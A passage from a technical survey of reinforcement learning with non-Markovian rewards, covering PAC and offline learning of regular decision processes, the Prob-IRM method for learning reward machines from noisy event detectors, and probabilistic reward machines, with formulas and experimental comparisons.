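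Brafman and De Giacomo wrote such conditions in a temporal logic that is exactly as expressive as regular expressions. Later papers start from the equivalent automaton, which has a finite set of states $Q$ and reads the agent's actions and observations. In state $q$, action $a$ produces observation $o$ with probability $\theta_o(o \mid q,a)$ and reward $r$ with probability $\theta_r(r \mid q,a)$. The automaton then moves deterministically to state $\tau(q,ao)$. An agent that knows the automaton can therefore work out the current state from its history, which is not true of partially observable environments in general.

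In a reward machine, as first defined, history affects only the reward. Carrying coffee changes the reward the agent receives at the office, but not how it moves. In a regular decision process, history can affect both rewards and state transitions. In the cookie domain, for instance, the automaton's state combines the agent's current observation with one of the four cookie states from LRM's perfect reward machine. Like reward machines, regular decision processes cannot count without limit, so none can represent a reward for a robot that serves exactly as many cups of coffee as people have requested.

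### Probably approximately correct learning

JIRP's convergence theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many episodes and gives no bound on how many are enough. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee includes a bound on the number of steps needed. The user chooses an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of steps must be polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ and specified parameters of the environment. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, the probability that the policy falls short of the optimum by more than 0.05 must be at most 1%.

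The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on its parameters, because one of them can be very large even in an environment that looks simple.

### Learning by exploration

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gave the first PAC guarantee for regular decision processes. In its running example, an agent crosses a grid two cells wide and $m$ columns long, with an enemy in one of the two cells of each column. Each enemy has two possible probabilities of being in the upper cell, and all the enemies switch to their other probability whenever the agent runs into any enemy. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each enemy it avoids. To choose well, it has to remember its column and which set of probabilities applies, so the automaton has $2m$ states.

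The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, and at every step it ends the episode with a small fixed probability. Each episode is then a string of action-observation-reward symbols, and a probabilistic automaton generates these strings.
2. AdaCT, an existing algorithm for learning probabilistic automata, reconstructs the automaton. It extends known states by one symbol at a time and looks at what followed each extension in the data. If the distribution of futures resembles that of a known state, AdaCT merges the two. If it differs from them all, AdaCT adds a new state.
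3. The agent estimates the probability of each reward and next state for every state and action. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are those of the automaton.
4. Value iteration, a standard planning method, solves this process. The agent then runs the automaton alongside the environment and takes the best action for the current state.

Since the agent does not know how many states there are, it repeats the procedure with a larger guess and more data each time.

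Merging histories into states combines the data from all the histories that lead to the same state. This helps because the agent may never see the same long history twice. An earlier method by Abadi and Brafman compared the statistics of individual histories, whose probabilities shrink exponentially with the length of the grid.

The guarantee is polynomial in seven parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Why it matters |
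|---|---|---|
| $\lvert A\rvert$ | number of actions | the agent has to try all of them |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | how far ahead rewards count | errors in the model add up over more steps |
| $R_{\max}$ | largest reward | the same error in a probability costs more |
| $n$ | number of automaton states | the agent needs data about each one |
| $1/\rho$ | $\rho$ is the chance of reaching the least accessible state within $n$ random steps | remote states yield little data |
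| $1/\eta$ | $\eta$ is the smallest nonzero probability of an observation | rare transitions take long to appear |
| $1/\mu$ | $\mu$ is the distinguishability, the smallest gap between the futures of two states | similar states take more data to separate |

The gap between two states is the largest difference in the probability of any one future sequence. In the enemy grid, if the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, a particular move followed by no enemy has a probability of 0.375 in one state and 0.125 in the other, so the gap is 0.25. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is 0.01. The data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the second case needs about 625 times as much.

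Ronca and De Giacomo prove that none of the seven parameters can be left out if noisy parity functions are hard to learn. A parity function computes whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong. Cryptographers commonly assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the subset. A small automaton can compute the parity, but its states have nearly indistinguishable futures. An algorithm whose guarantee did not depend on $\mu$ would therefore contradict the assumption.

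If the agent knows an upper bound $\hat n$ on the number of states, the expected number of actions it needs is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|A|\,\hat n\,|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2}+\frac{\hat n^2\,|\Sigma|^2\,|A|^2\,R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the term $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ alone equals $10^{12}$. Without a known bound on the states, the exponent is 30 instead of 6, and the factor is $10^{60}$. These are upper bounds for the worst case, so the algorithm may need far less, but they cannot help anyone decide how long to train.

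Random exploration is also wasteful once the agent knows part of the automaton. In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022), the agent uses the unfinished automaton to plan its exploration. Within the part it has learned, the agent either finds a nearly optimal policy or goes to the edge of that part, beyond which it acts at random. This version could handle the enemy grid with up to 64 columns. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could not see its position in 20% of steps, it took about 500,000 episodes to behave optimally.

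It did poorly on several small tasks with low distinguishability. Ronca and colleagues also compared it with LRM, and neither method converged on the other's test domains. They attribute their method's failures to low distinguishability and suspect that LRM failed because of its local search.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

RegORL learns offline from a fixed set of episodes. In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) assume that all episodes have the same length $H$ and come from one behaviour policy, unknown to the learner. RegORL splits the dataset in half and learns the automaton from the first half. It then runs the automaton on the second half and replaces every observation with the resulting state. This makes the second half Markovian, so any offline algorithm for Markov decision processes can learn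 a policy from it.

AdaCT-H, a version of AdaCT for episodes of fixed length, learns the automaton one time step at a time. It extends each state at step $t$ by every action-observation pair to obtain candidates for step $t+1$. Each candidate comes with its suffixes, the remainders of the episodes that passed through it. The candidate with the most suffixes becomes a state. AdaCT-H compares each of the others with the states it has already accepted, using the distance

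$$L^p_\infty(p_1,p_2)=\max_{e}\,\big|\,p_1(e)-p_2(e)\,\big|.$$

Here $e$ ranges over all sequences with which the rest of the episode could begin, and $p_1(e)$ and $p_2(e)$ are their frequencies in the two sets of suffixes. AdaCT-H treats two candidates as different states if the distance is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(8(ARO)^{H-t}/\delta\big)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the size of the smaller set, and $A$, $R$ and $O$ are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations. Otherwise it merges them.

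For this test to work, the behaviour policy must choose its actions based only on the automaton's state. If it acted differently after two histories that lead to the same state, their futures would differ because of the policy, and AdaCT-H would split the state. The policy must also keep distinct states distinguishable, so any two at the same step must be at least some $\mu_0 > 0$ apart. If a policy always turns left at a junction, for instance, its data cannot distinguish states that differ only in what lies to the right. This condition fails easily. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026), $\mu_0$ is exactly zero in three of four small test environments.

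According to the 2023 paper, the first half of the dataset needs on the order of $\sqrt{H}/(d_{\min}\,\mu_0)$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability of a particular combination of state, action and observation at its time step. As Deb, Cipollone and colleagues reported in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (2025), the proof contains a mistake, and the bound needs a further factor of $\sqrt H/\mu_0$. The corrected requirement is therefore on the order of

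$$\frac{H}{d_{\min}\,\mu_0^2}.$$

The second half must contain enough episodes for the offline algorithm. The algorithm that Cipollone and colleagues use as an example requires on the order of $H^3|Q|\,C^*/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The concentrability coefficient $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the optimal behaviour. If an optimal agent reaches some state and takes a certain action there in 90% of episodes, but only 1% of the recorded episodes contain that step, $C^*$ is at least 90.

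The guarantee for recovering the whole automaton also requires the behaviour policy to try every action in every state. A variant of AdaCT-H avoids this requirement by leaving out states that the behaviour policy rarely reaches, and needs only a finite $C^*$. The resulting loss of reward is bounded.

Cipollone and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H/\mu_1 + C^*H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Here $\mu_1$ measures distinguishability by adding up the differences over all possible futures, while $\mu_0$ uses only the largest. Many small differences can have a large sum, so $\mu_1$ can be much larger than $\mu_0$, and RegORL may need far more data than the lower bound.

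### The T-maze

The T-maze, which Bram Bakker used in 2001 to test recurrent neural networks, shows how large the gap can be. An agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a T-junction. A cue at the start indicates whether the goal is up or down at the junction, and the agent never sees the cue again. In the version used by Deb and colleagues, each observation in the corridor is one of two patterns unrelated to the goal, chosen by a fair coin toss. Suppose that under the behaviour policy, the agent always walks to the junction and then turns up or down with equal probability.

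The automaton has to remember the cue, so AdaCT-H must separate the state after an "up" cue from the state after a "down" cue. Their futures are identical until the agent turns, and any single sequence that includes the turn must also specify every pattern along the corridor. With ten patterns, a particular sequence that ends in a rewarded turn upwards has probability $(1/2)^{10}\cdot\tfrac12 = 1/2048$ after one cue and 0 after the other. So $\mu_0$ is 1/2048, and it halves with every additional cell. Yet the difference is easy to see in the records, because half of all episodes with an "up" cue end with a reward for turning up and none with a "down" cue do.

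The problem also arises without coin tosses. In the 2024 preprint *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, all corridor observations were the same, but the recorded agent moved at random. This spread the probability over many possible paths, so $\mu_0$ again shrank exponentially with the length of the corridor.

### Comparing sets of futures

Deb and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the probabilities of sets of futures. In formal language theory, a set of strings is a language, so they call the new distance a language metric. For a chosen family $\mathcal X$ of languages, it is

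$$L_{\mathcal X}(p_1,p_2)=\max_{X\in\mathcal X}\,\big|\,p_1(X)-p_2(X)\,\big|.$$

If each language contains all the futures with one particular beginning, the distance is the same as the old one. If the family contains every possible set of futures, it is the total variation distance, which separates states best but is impractical to estimate. Deb and colleagues use families between these two extremes. Each of the simplest languages contains all futures in which a certain action, observation or reward occurs at some point. The next level also includes pairs, such as a certain action together with a certain reward, and the third adds triples. Larger families require up to $j$ of these patterns to occur in order, with anything in between.

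Pairs are enough for the T-maze. The language "at some point, the agent moves up and receives a reward of 1" has probability 1/2 after one cue and 0 after the other, however long the corridor is.

The new statistical test needs far fewer suffixes than the old one. With ten corridor patterns, four actions, five observations, two rewards and $\delta = 0.05$, the old test's threshold falls below 1/2048 only when each set contains more than 400 million suffixes. The new test's threshold uses the number of languages (49 here) in place of the number of possible futures, and it falls below 1/2 with about 60 suffixes in each set.

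However, the user has to choose the family of languages, and the guarantee holds only if that family separates all the states. Single patterns may not separate two states that differ only in the order of later events. A larger family requires little extra data, because the amount needed depends on the logarithm of the number of languages. But that number can grow as $(AOR)^j$, and the algorithm has to check every language. The new bound also still contains the inverse of the probability of the rarest step under the optimal policy, and this inverse can be exponential in $H$ if some state is very hard to reach.

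Deb and colleagues' other change saves memory by replacing the separate counter for every suffix with a Count-Min-Sketch, a small table of shared counters. In each row, a random hash function assigns every suffix to a column. When a suffix occurs, the algorithm adds one to its counter in every row. To look up a count, it takes the smallest of these counters, since collisions with other suffixes can only make a counter too large. Five rows and 272 columns, or 1,360 counters, are enough to keep the overestimate below 1% of the total count with 99% probability.

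The sketch does not reduce the amount of data or the running time, because the algorithm still uses the old distance and must go through all the suffixes. The proof also does not work when the sketch is combined with the language metric, because one suffix can belong to many languages, so the counts can add up to much more than the number of suffixes.

### Results on small problems

The 2025 experiments compared both versions of AdaCT-H with FlexFringe, an established program for learning probabilistic automata that uses heuristics that have no guarantees. The domains were an enemy grid, a T-maze, the cookie domain, and two older benchmarks for partial observability. The table gives the average reward of the resulting policy, with the number of automaton states in brackets. The maximum reward is 4 in the T-maze and 1 elsewhere.

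| Domain | $H$ | FlexFringe | Sketch | Language metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy grid | 5 | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) |
| T-maze | 5 | 0.0 (29) | 4.0 (104) | 4.0 (18) |
| Cookie | 9 | 1.0 (220) | 1.0 (116) | 1.0 (91) |
| Cheese | 6 | 0.69 (669) | 0.40 (1,158) | 0.87 (1,178) |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 0.33 (897) | timed out | 0.86 (6,098) |

The language metric gave the best policy, or tied for it, in every domain, and learning the automaton never took more than 30 seconds. The sketch version took 207 seconds on Cheese and exceeded the 1,800-second limit on Mini-hall. Deb and colleagues write that the language version was faster than FlexFringe everywhere except in the T-maze, and that Mini-hall was the only domain where its automaton was larger than FlexFringe's. Both statements fit the 2024 results but not the 2025 results, in which the language version was slightly slower than FlexFringe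 on Mini-hall and its automaton for Cheese had grown from 326 states to 1,178.

A separate experiment varied the length of the T-maze's corridor, with 100 episodes per run. That is about 50 for each cue, close to the 60 that the test above requires. With the language metric, the running time and the number of states grew linearly, and the method still worked with a corridor of 100 cells. With the sketch, both grew exponentially, and 20 runs took more than 1,800 seconds once episodes were longer than 15 steps.

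Apart from this corridor, the longest episodes had 15 steps, compared with 5,000 in LRM's cookie experiments. AdaCT-H uses separate states for every time step, so it would need at least 5,000 states for episodes that long, and it could not apply what it learned about the cookie at step 10 to the same situation at step 200. Deb and colleagues leave learning automata with cycles, which could reuse states across time steps, to future work.

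## Prob-IRM: learning from unreliable event detectors

JIRP and ISA accept only machines that fit every stored trace, so a single false label can rule out every machine. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that has to bring coffee to the office without crossing an obstacle.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
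|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | coffee | | | |
| Row 2 | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

Suppose the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in row 1, column 4. From the coffee, the agent can go right twice and then down to the office, which earns a reward of 1. It can also go right once, down onto the real obstacle in column 3, and right to the office, which earns no reward. The detector produces the same labels on both routes (nothing, obstacle, office), so no reward machine can reproduce both rewards.

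Some false labels are harmless. If the task accepts either coffee or water, and the detector reports coffee where there is water, a machine that reacts only to coffee still gives the right rewards. But intermittent errors can cause the same contradiction as the false obstacle. If the sensor misses the coffee on a successful trip, the trace is $o$, which is also the trace when the agent visits the office without coffee and doesn't succeed. If the errors don't cause a contradiction, an exact learner adds states to explain them.

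Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) can leave a trace unexplained, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In October 2026, the same six researchers published the extended version, which replaced the Q-tables with neural networks and added continuous environments. Like ISA, both versions use ILASP to search for the automaton.

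### How much a detection is worth

A noisy labelling function gives every proposition a probability at each step, instead of a yes or no. Prob-IRM calculates this probability from the sensor's sensitivity (the chance that it fires when the event occurs), its specificity (the chance that it does not fire when the event does not occur), and how common the event is.

For example, an OfficeWorld grid has 9 by 12 squares and two coffee machines, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. If the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives

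$$P(c \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}+0.01\cdot\frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

An agent that visits every square 100 times visits coffee machines 200 times and other squares 10,600 times. The sensor fires correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so about a third of its detections are wrong. When the sensor doesn't fire, the chance that the square has a coffee machine is 0.0002.

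Parac and colleagues describe noise levels by the probability that a detection is real, which they call sensor confidence. The levels correspond to the following accuracies on this grid.

| Sensor confidence | Sensor accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.65 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.1% |

The noisiest sensors in the main 2026 experiments had a confidence of 0.8, so they were more accurate than the 99% sensor in the example. The 2024 experiments included sensors with a confidence as low as 0.5.

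### Weighted examples

ILASP needs traces with definite labels, so Prob-IRM draws ten versions of every noisy trace. At each step, it includes each proposition with the probability that the labelling function gives. Suppose a successful episode contains one coffee detection and a later office detection, both with a confidence of 0.9. If we ignore the tiny probabilities at all other steps, the versions have these chances:

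| Version | Chance |
|---|---|
| $c, o$ | 81% |
| $c$ | 9% |
| $o$ | 9% |
| empty | 1% |

All ten versions count as successes because the agent knows how the episode ended. Prob-IRM also adds the beginnings of successful and failed traces as unfinished examples, so the trace $c, o$ yields the unfinished example $c$.

Each example has a penalty, and ILASP looks for the program with the lowest score:

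$$\text{score} = \text{length of the program} + \text{penalties of the examples it fails to explain}.$$

Prob-IRM merges identical versions into one example and multiplies its penalty by the number of copies. It also divides the penalty by the number of examples with the same outcome, so that common outcomes don't outweigh rare ones. If $o$ makes up 9% of the successes and 30% of the unfinished examples, leaving the success unexplained incurs the smaller penalty. Prob-IRM can therefore resolve the contradiction, which would make ISA fail.

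The division matters most at the start, because a randomly moving agent steps on decorations more often than it delivers coffee. When Parac and colleagues removed the division, the first machine captured only the failures.

The total of all penalties controls how much detail the machine includes. On the coffee-and-mail task, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals produced better results, but with more variation between runs. The main experiments used a total of 3,200.

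ISA adds a state only when no smaller automaton explains every trace. That rule fails here because ILASP can leave traces unexplained, so a very small automaton is always a valid answer. Prob-IRM therefore lets ILASP use up to ten states from the start, and the length term discourages unnecessary ones.

Weighting by frequency causes another problem once the agent has learned a good policy and repeats nearly the same route. The share of other valid traces shrinks until ILASP can treat them as noise. An exact learner avoids this problem because it must fit every stored trace, even one seen only once.

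To preserve what it has learned, Prob-IRM also generates examples from the current machine. It lists every path from the initial state to success or failure, takes all subsequences of the conditions along each path, and turns each subsequence into a trace. For a machine that requires coffee and then the office, this gives $c, o$ as a success and $c$ alone and $o$ alone as unfinished. These examples count a quarter as much as sampled ones, which limits the harm if the current machine is wrong. The generated examples made learning substantially faster on WaterWorld's four-colour task at a confidence of 0.8.

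### Acting on a belief

The agent cannot be certain which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability $b_t(u)$ for every state $u$. After each step it updates them:

$$b_{t+1}(u)=\sum_{u'}\sum_{\ell} b_t(u')\,P(\ell)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u',\ell)=u].$$

Here $P(\ell)$ is the probability of label $\ell$ at that step, and the last factor is 1 if $\ell$ leads from $u'$ to $u$ and 0 otherwise. At the start of the coffee task, the agent is almost certain that the machine is in $u_0$. When the 99% sensor fires, the probability of $u_0$ falls to about 0.35, and the probability of $u_1$, the state for carrying coffee, rises to about 0.65. The policy network receives these probabilities and the state of the environment. The 2024 agent instead rounded the probabilities and looked up its Q-values in a table.

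The agent's training rewards come from the same probabilities. At each step, the reward is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure.

Prob-IRM also adapts ISA's shaping reward by averaging the potentials of the machine states, weighted by their probabilities. In a four-state automaton with no direct edge from $u_0$ to success, picking up coffee earns 0.97 if the pickup is certain, as in the ISA example. With probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, the average potential after the pickup is 2.65 instead of 3, and the reward falls to $0.99\cdot 2.65 - 2 = 0.62$. In the 2024 experiments with noise on every sensor in the coffee task, shaping greatly reduced the number of training episodes and helped most when noise was high. In the 2026 experiments, shaping still sped up learning, but by about the same amount at every noise level.

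### Deciding when to relearn

With noisy labels, the agent cannot distinguish a counterexample from a sensor error, so Prob-IRM waits for evidence to accumulate. After each episode, it takes the probability $p$ that the machine assigned to the actual outcome (success, failure or unfinished) and records the cross-entropy error, $-\ln p$. If the machine assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "unfinished" and the episode is unfinished, the error is almost zero. If the episode ends in a success to which the machine assigned a probability of 0.0001, the error is 9.2.

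ILASP searches for a new machine when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 0.55. The 2024 paper by Parać and colleagues mistakenly reverses this rule, calling for a new search when the error falls below the threshold. The 2026 version corrects the mistake and adds a safeguard that the new machine must score better than the current one. It also keeps the original minimum number of episodes between searches. With both restrictions in place, varying the threshold from 0 to 2 made little difference on the coffee-and-mail task. The agent must relearn its policy from scratch whenever the machine changes.

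### Results with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues tested the 2026 version at confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, using five sets of ten random OfficeWorld maps and five random starting positions in WaterWorld. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where both the coffee and mail sensors were noisy. ISA treated the sensor readings as correct. Recurrent PPO had no reward machine and used an LSTM as memory.

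| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved at all levels | good only without noise | not solved reliably |
| Coffee and mail | solved at all levels | good only without noise | not solved |
| Visit A, B, C, D | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | not solved |
| Red, green, blue | solved at all levels | good only without noise | much slower |
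| Red before green, blue at any time | solved at all levels | good only without noise | slower, but solved |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | solved at all levels | failed even without noise | no progress |

One difficult random seed caused the drop on the four-place task at 0.8. ISA's noise-free failure on the four-colour task came from the large batches of traces described earlier, but its other failures appeared only with noisy labels. Even the noisiest sensors here were right more than 99% of the time, so these other failures are good evidence that an exact learner needs nearly error-free labels.

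The comparison with recurrent PPO is less controlled, because the agents with reward machines received shaping rewards and recurrent PPO did not. Shaping probably does not explain the whole gap, since Prob-IRM reached a similar final level of performance on the coffee task without it.

Learning is harder when every sensor is noisy. In 2024, runs of the coffee task with a confidence of 0.5 on all three relevant sensors did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical minimum at about 0.75. In the 2026 version of this setting, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one.

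Another test replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, which is closer to how a real detector would work. Their average F1 scores, which reflect both missed events and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. On the coffee task, Prob-IRM did slightly worse than an agent with a hand-written machine, and neither reached the best possible performance.

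A simpler alternative is to treat an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. When every sensor had a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well in the coffee task, and a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible. Each sensor outputs 0.8 when it fires and nearly zero when it doesn't, so a threshold accepts either every detection or none.

### Why longer sequences fail

At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit sequences of up to three places. Performance was worse with four places and collapsed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free successful trace falls exponentially with task length. If each required detection has a probability of 0.8, a sampled version of a successful trace contains all of them 51% of the time for three places, 41% for four and 33% for five.

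False alarms add to the problem. For a place that occupies one square out of 108, a confidence of 0.8 means about one false alarm every 430 steps. Episodes of the four-place task can last 1,000 steps, and an untrained agent may need most of them. If the sensor for every place is this noisy, a 1,000-step episode contains about seven false alarms with three places and twelve with five. As places are added, clean examples of success become rare and the machine that ILASP has to find gets larger.

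The search also takes longer. On the coffee task, ILASP used less than 0.01% of the running time at every noise level. On the four-place task, its average share rose from 0.2% without noise to 27% at 0.8, and the share reached 75% in the worst run.

### Known outcomes and other assumptions

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or was left unfinished. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the result. The method uses this knowledge to mark the examples for ILASP and to measure the error that triggers a new search. The assumption fails for a robot that has to judge from its own unreliable sensors whether it delivered the coffee.

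The method also assumes that rewards are 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so it does not handle noisy rewards. The designer has to supply the event vocabulary and a detector with meaningful probabilities. Each event's probability may depend only on its own sensor, so the method does not cover cases where one fault, such as a smudged camera, causes several errors at once.

ISA's proof that the automaton eventually stops changing does not apply to Prob-IRM, because a new machine can fail on traces that an earlier one explained. Parac and colleagues construct a task that succeeds at either $A$ or $B$. The penalties for unexplained traces add up to 10, each edge adds 6 to a machine's score, and Prob-IRM picks the machine with the lowest score. The correct machine needs two edges and scores 12. A machine with only the edge for the more common place scores 6 plus a penalty of at most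 5, so Prob-IRM always picks it instead. As the frequencies of $A$ and $B$ shift, Prob-IRM switches back and forth between the two wrong machines.

Each switch needs more new traces than the last, and the hundredth machine would take about 500 million. Endless switching is therefore unlikely in practice, but ILASP never selects the correct machine in this example, even without noise. An edge adds little compared with a total penalty of 3,200, so ILASP should drop a genuine route only if it is very rare in the data.

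### Acting with a given machine

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier problem, in which the agent already has the correct machine but cannot detect events reliably. The paper identifies a flaw in the belief update used by Prob-IRM, which is that it treats every reading as independent evidence.

In their example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite. It gives one square a 30% chance of containing gold. After digging there once, it correctly believes that it has gold with probability 0.3. After a second dig, the update raises this to $1-0.7^2 = 0.51$ because it treats the digs as independent, although both are in the same square, which either contains gold or does not. The trained agent dug in the same square repeatedly to increase its belief.

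In another environment, an agent had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. With the same update, the agent often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen was clean grew at every step. In a driving task, an agent that used a threshold of 50% had only a forward-facing camera, so it often reversed through red lights without registering a violation.

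The best method used a neural network to estimate the machine state from the whole history, so it could learn which readings were repeats. It performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels, while recurrent PPO made little progress. But the network trained on 2,000 episodes labeled with the true machine state at every step, and the policy trained on true rewards. Prob-IRM could not use this method, because nobody knows the true machine states when the machine is unknown.

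Prob-IRM can make the same error. If the agent in the coffee example keeps walking into the wall beside the coffee machine while the sensor fires, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. In principle the error could do more harm here than in the gold example, because Li and colleagues trained their agents on true rewards, whereas Prob-IRM calculates rewards from the agent's beliefs. Parac and colleagues report that the error had little effect in their experiments, though they did not test its effect separately.

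### Learning what the detections mean

Verginis and colleagues keep an exact learner and try to correct the labels. Their agent stores a probability that each proposition holds at each square and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation. It treats a proposition as present if its probability is at least 0.5, and runs JIRP on the resulting labels.

Correcting the labels would make stored traces inconsistent with new traces. The agent therefore learns from one fixed set of labels while it improves a second set in the background. When the two sets differ by more than a small threshold, it adopts the second set and discards the machine, the Q-functions and all stored counterexamples.

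The method converges to an optimal policy if the labels become entirely correct after finitely many episodes and the episodes satisfy JIRP's length requirement. The sensor can be inaccurate, but it must fire at different rates when an event is present and when it is absent, and the agent must know both rates. In the experiments, a sensor that was always wrong worked about as well as one that was always right.

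Verginis and colleagues tested the method on floor plans of real houses, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. The method found a reward machine in all 75 plans, and the median run learned the task in 40,000 to 49,000 steps, depending on the sensor. Without label updates, inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans, and the median for the other 63 was about 190,000 steps. In a separate calculation, the labels settled after about 500 updates, so correcting them took little of the training time.

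The method of Verginis and colleagues suits a building whose layout never changes. Parać and colleagues point out that it fails if the coffee machine moves between episodes, because the agent combines observations of the same square from different visits. Prob-IRM's examples contain events but not positions, so it can learn from many different maps, but it never improves its detector. The two methods could be combined by giving the corrected labels to Prob-IRM as input. Both have been practical only for small machines. Inference in the method of Verginis and colleagues became too slow above seven states, and in 2024 Parać and colleagues named machines with more than seven states as a goal for future work.

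## Learning machines whose rewards are random

Prob-IRM handles unreliable labels but needs dependable rewards. In some tasks, the detector is always right, but the same events earn different rewards on different occasions. This can happen in two ways in the coffee task. The coffee machine may malfunction one time in ten and produce weak coffee, which the office rejects. Picking up coffee is then a random transition, because it leads to the next stage only with probability 0.9. Alternatively, every coffee may be good but earn a random reward amount on delivery, say between 0.9 and 1.1. Parac and colleagues cite probabilistic reward machines for random transitions and stochastic reward machines for random reward amounts.

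### Why an exact learner never settles

Random rewards make it difficult to infer the machine, but they don't prevent an agent from learning a policy, because Q-learning converges even if the reward for a state and action varies around a fixed average. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that two machines have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards agree at every step of every label sequence.

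Suppose the first coffee delivery earns a reward of 0.9 and the second earns 1.1. The agent takes one step between the coffee machine and the office on the first trip and two on the second, perhaps because it bumped into a wall. Let $\emptyset$ stand for a step with an empty label. JIRP's sample then contains $(c,\emptyset,o)$ with rewards $(0,0,0.9)$, $(c,\emptyset,\emptyset,o)$ with rewards $(0,0,0,1.1)$, and $(o)$ with reward $(0)$ from a visit without coffee. A machine state has only one reward for the label $o$, so JIRP needs three states to produce the rewards 0, 0.9 and 1.1. If the next delivery earns 1.03, JIRP needs a fourth state. When delivery rewards come from a continuous range, almost every delivery adds a state.

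The larger machines are incorrect as well as larger than necessary. In the three-state machine, the reward depends on the number of steps since the pickup, so the agent learns to take the longer route. Eventually the agent receives a reward of 0.9 on that route. The sample then contains the same labels with two different rewards, so JIRP's search for a consistent machine never ends.

### Probabilistic reward machines

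*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) makes the transitions random. When the machine reads label $\ell$ in state $y$, it moves to state $y'$ with probability $\tau(y,\ell,y')$ and outputs the reward $\varrho(y,\ell,y')$, which comes from a finite set.

Their machine for the weak-coffee task has five states. From the initial state, $c$ leads to a good-coffee state with probability 0.9 and to a weak-coffee state with probability 0.1. Delivery gives a reward of 1 from the good-coffee state and 0 from the weak-coffee state. The remaining two are end states, where the agent can receive no further reward.

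The agent cannot tell the two kinds of coffee apart until it delivers them, so the algorithm learns a different machine with the same behaviour. In the learned machine, $c$ always leads to a single state for carrying coffee, and the chance event happens at the office. Dohmen and colleagues call such a machine reward-deterministic, because the label and the reward together determine the next state. An agent can therefore always work out which state the machine is in.

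Some probabilistic machines have no finite reward-deterministic equivalent. Suppose each press of the coffee machine's button has a 0.5 chance of filling the cup, and the agent can press repeatedly but cannot see whether the cup is full. The chance that a delivery earns a reward is 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Since every press earns a reward of 0, a reward-deterministic machine needs a new state for each number of presses, while a probabilistic machine with hidden transitions needs only three states.

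### L* with counts in the table

In AFRAI's version of L*, a single episode can settle a table entry. With random rewards, one observation is not enough, so Dohmen and colleagues store in each cell how often each reward has occurred. The prefixes also include rewards, because what comes next may depend on whether the office accepted the last coffee. For the weak-coffee task, part of the table might look like this:

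| Prefix | then $c$ | then $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 (200 times) | 0 (200 times) |
| $c$ with reward 0 | 0 (200 times) | 1 (181 times), 0 (19 times) |

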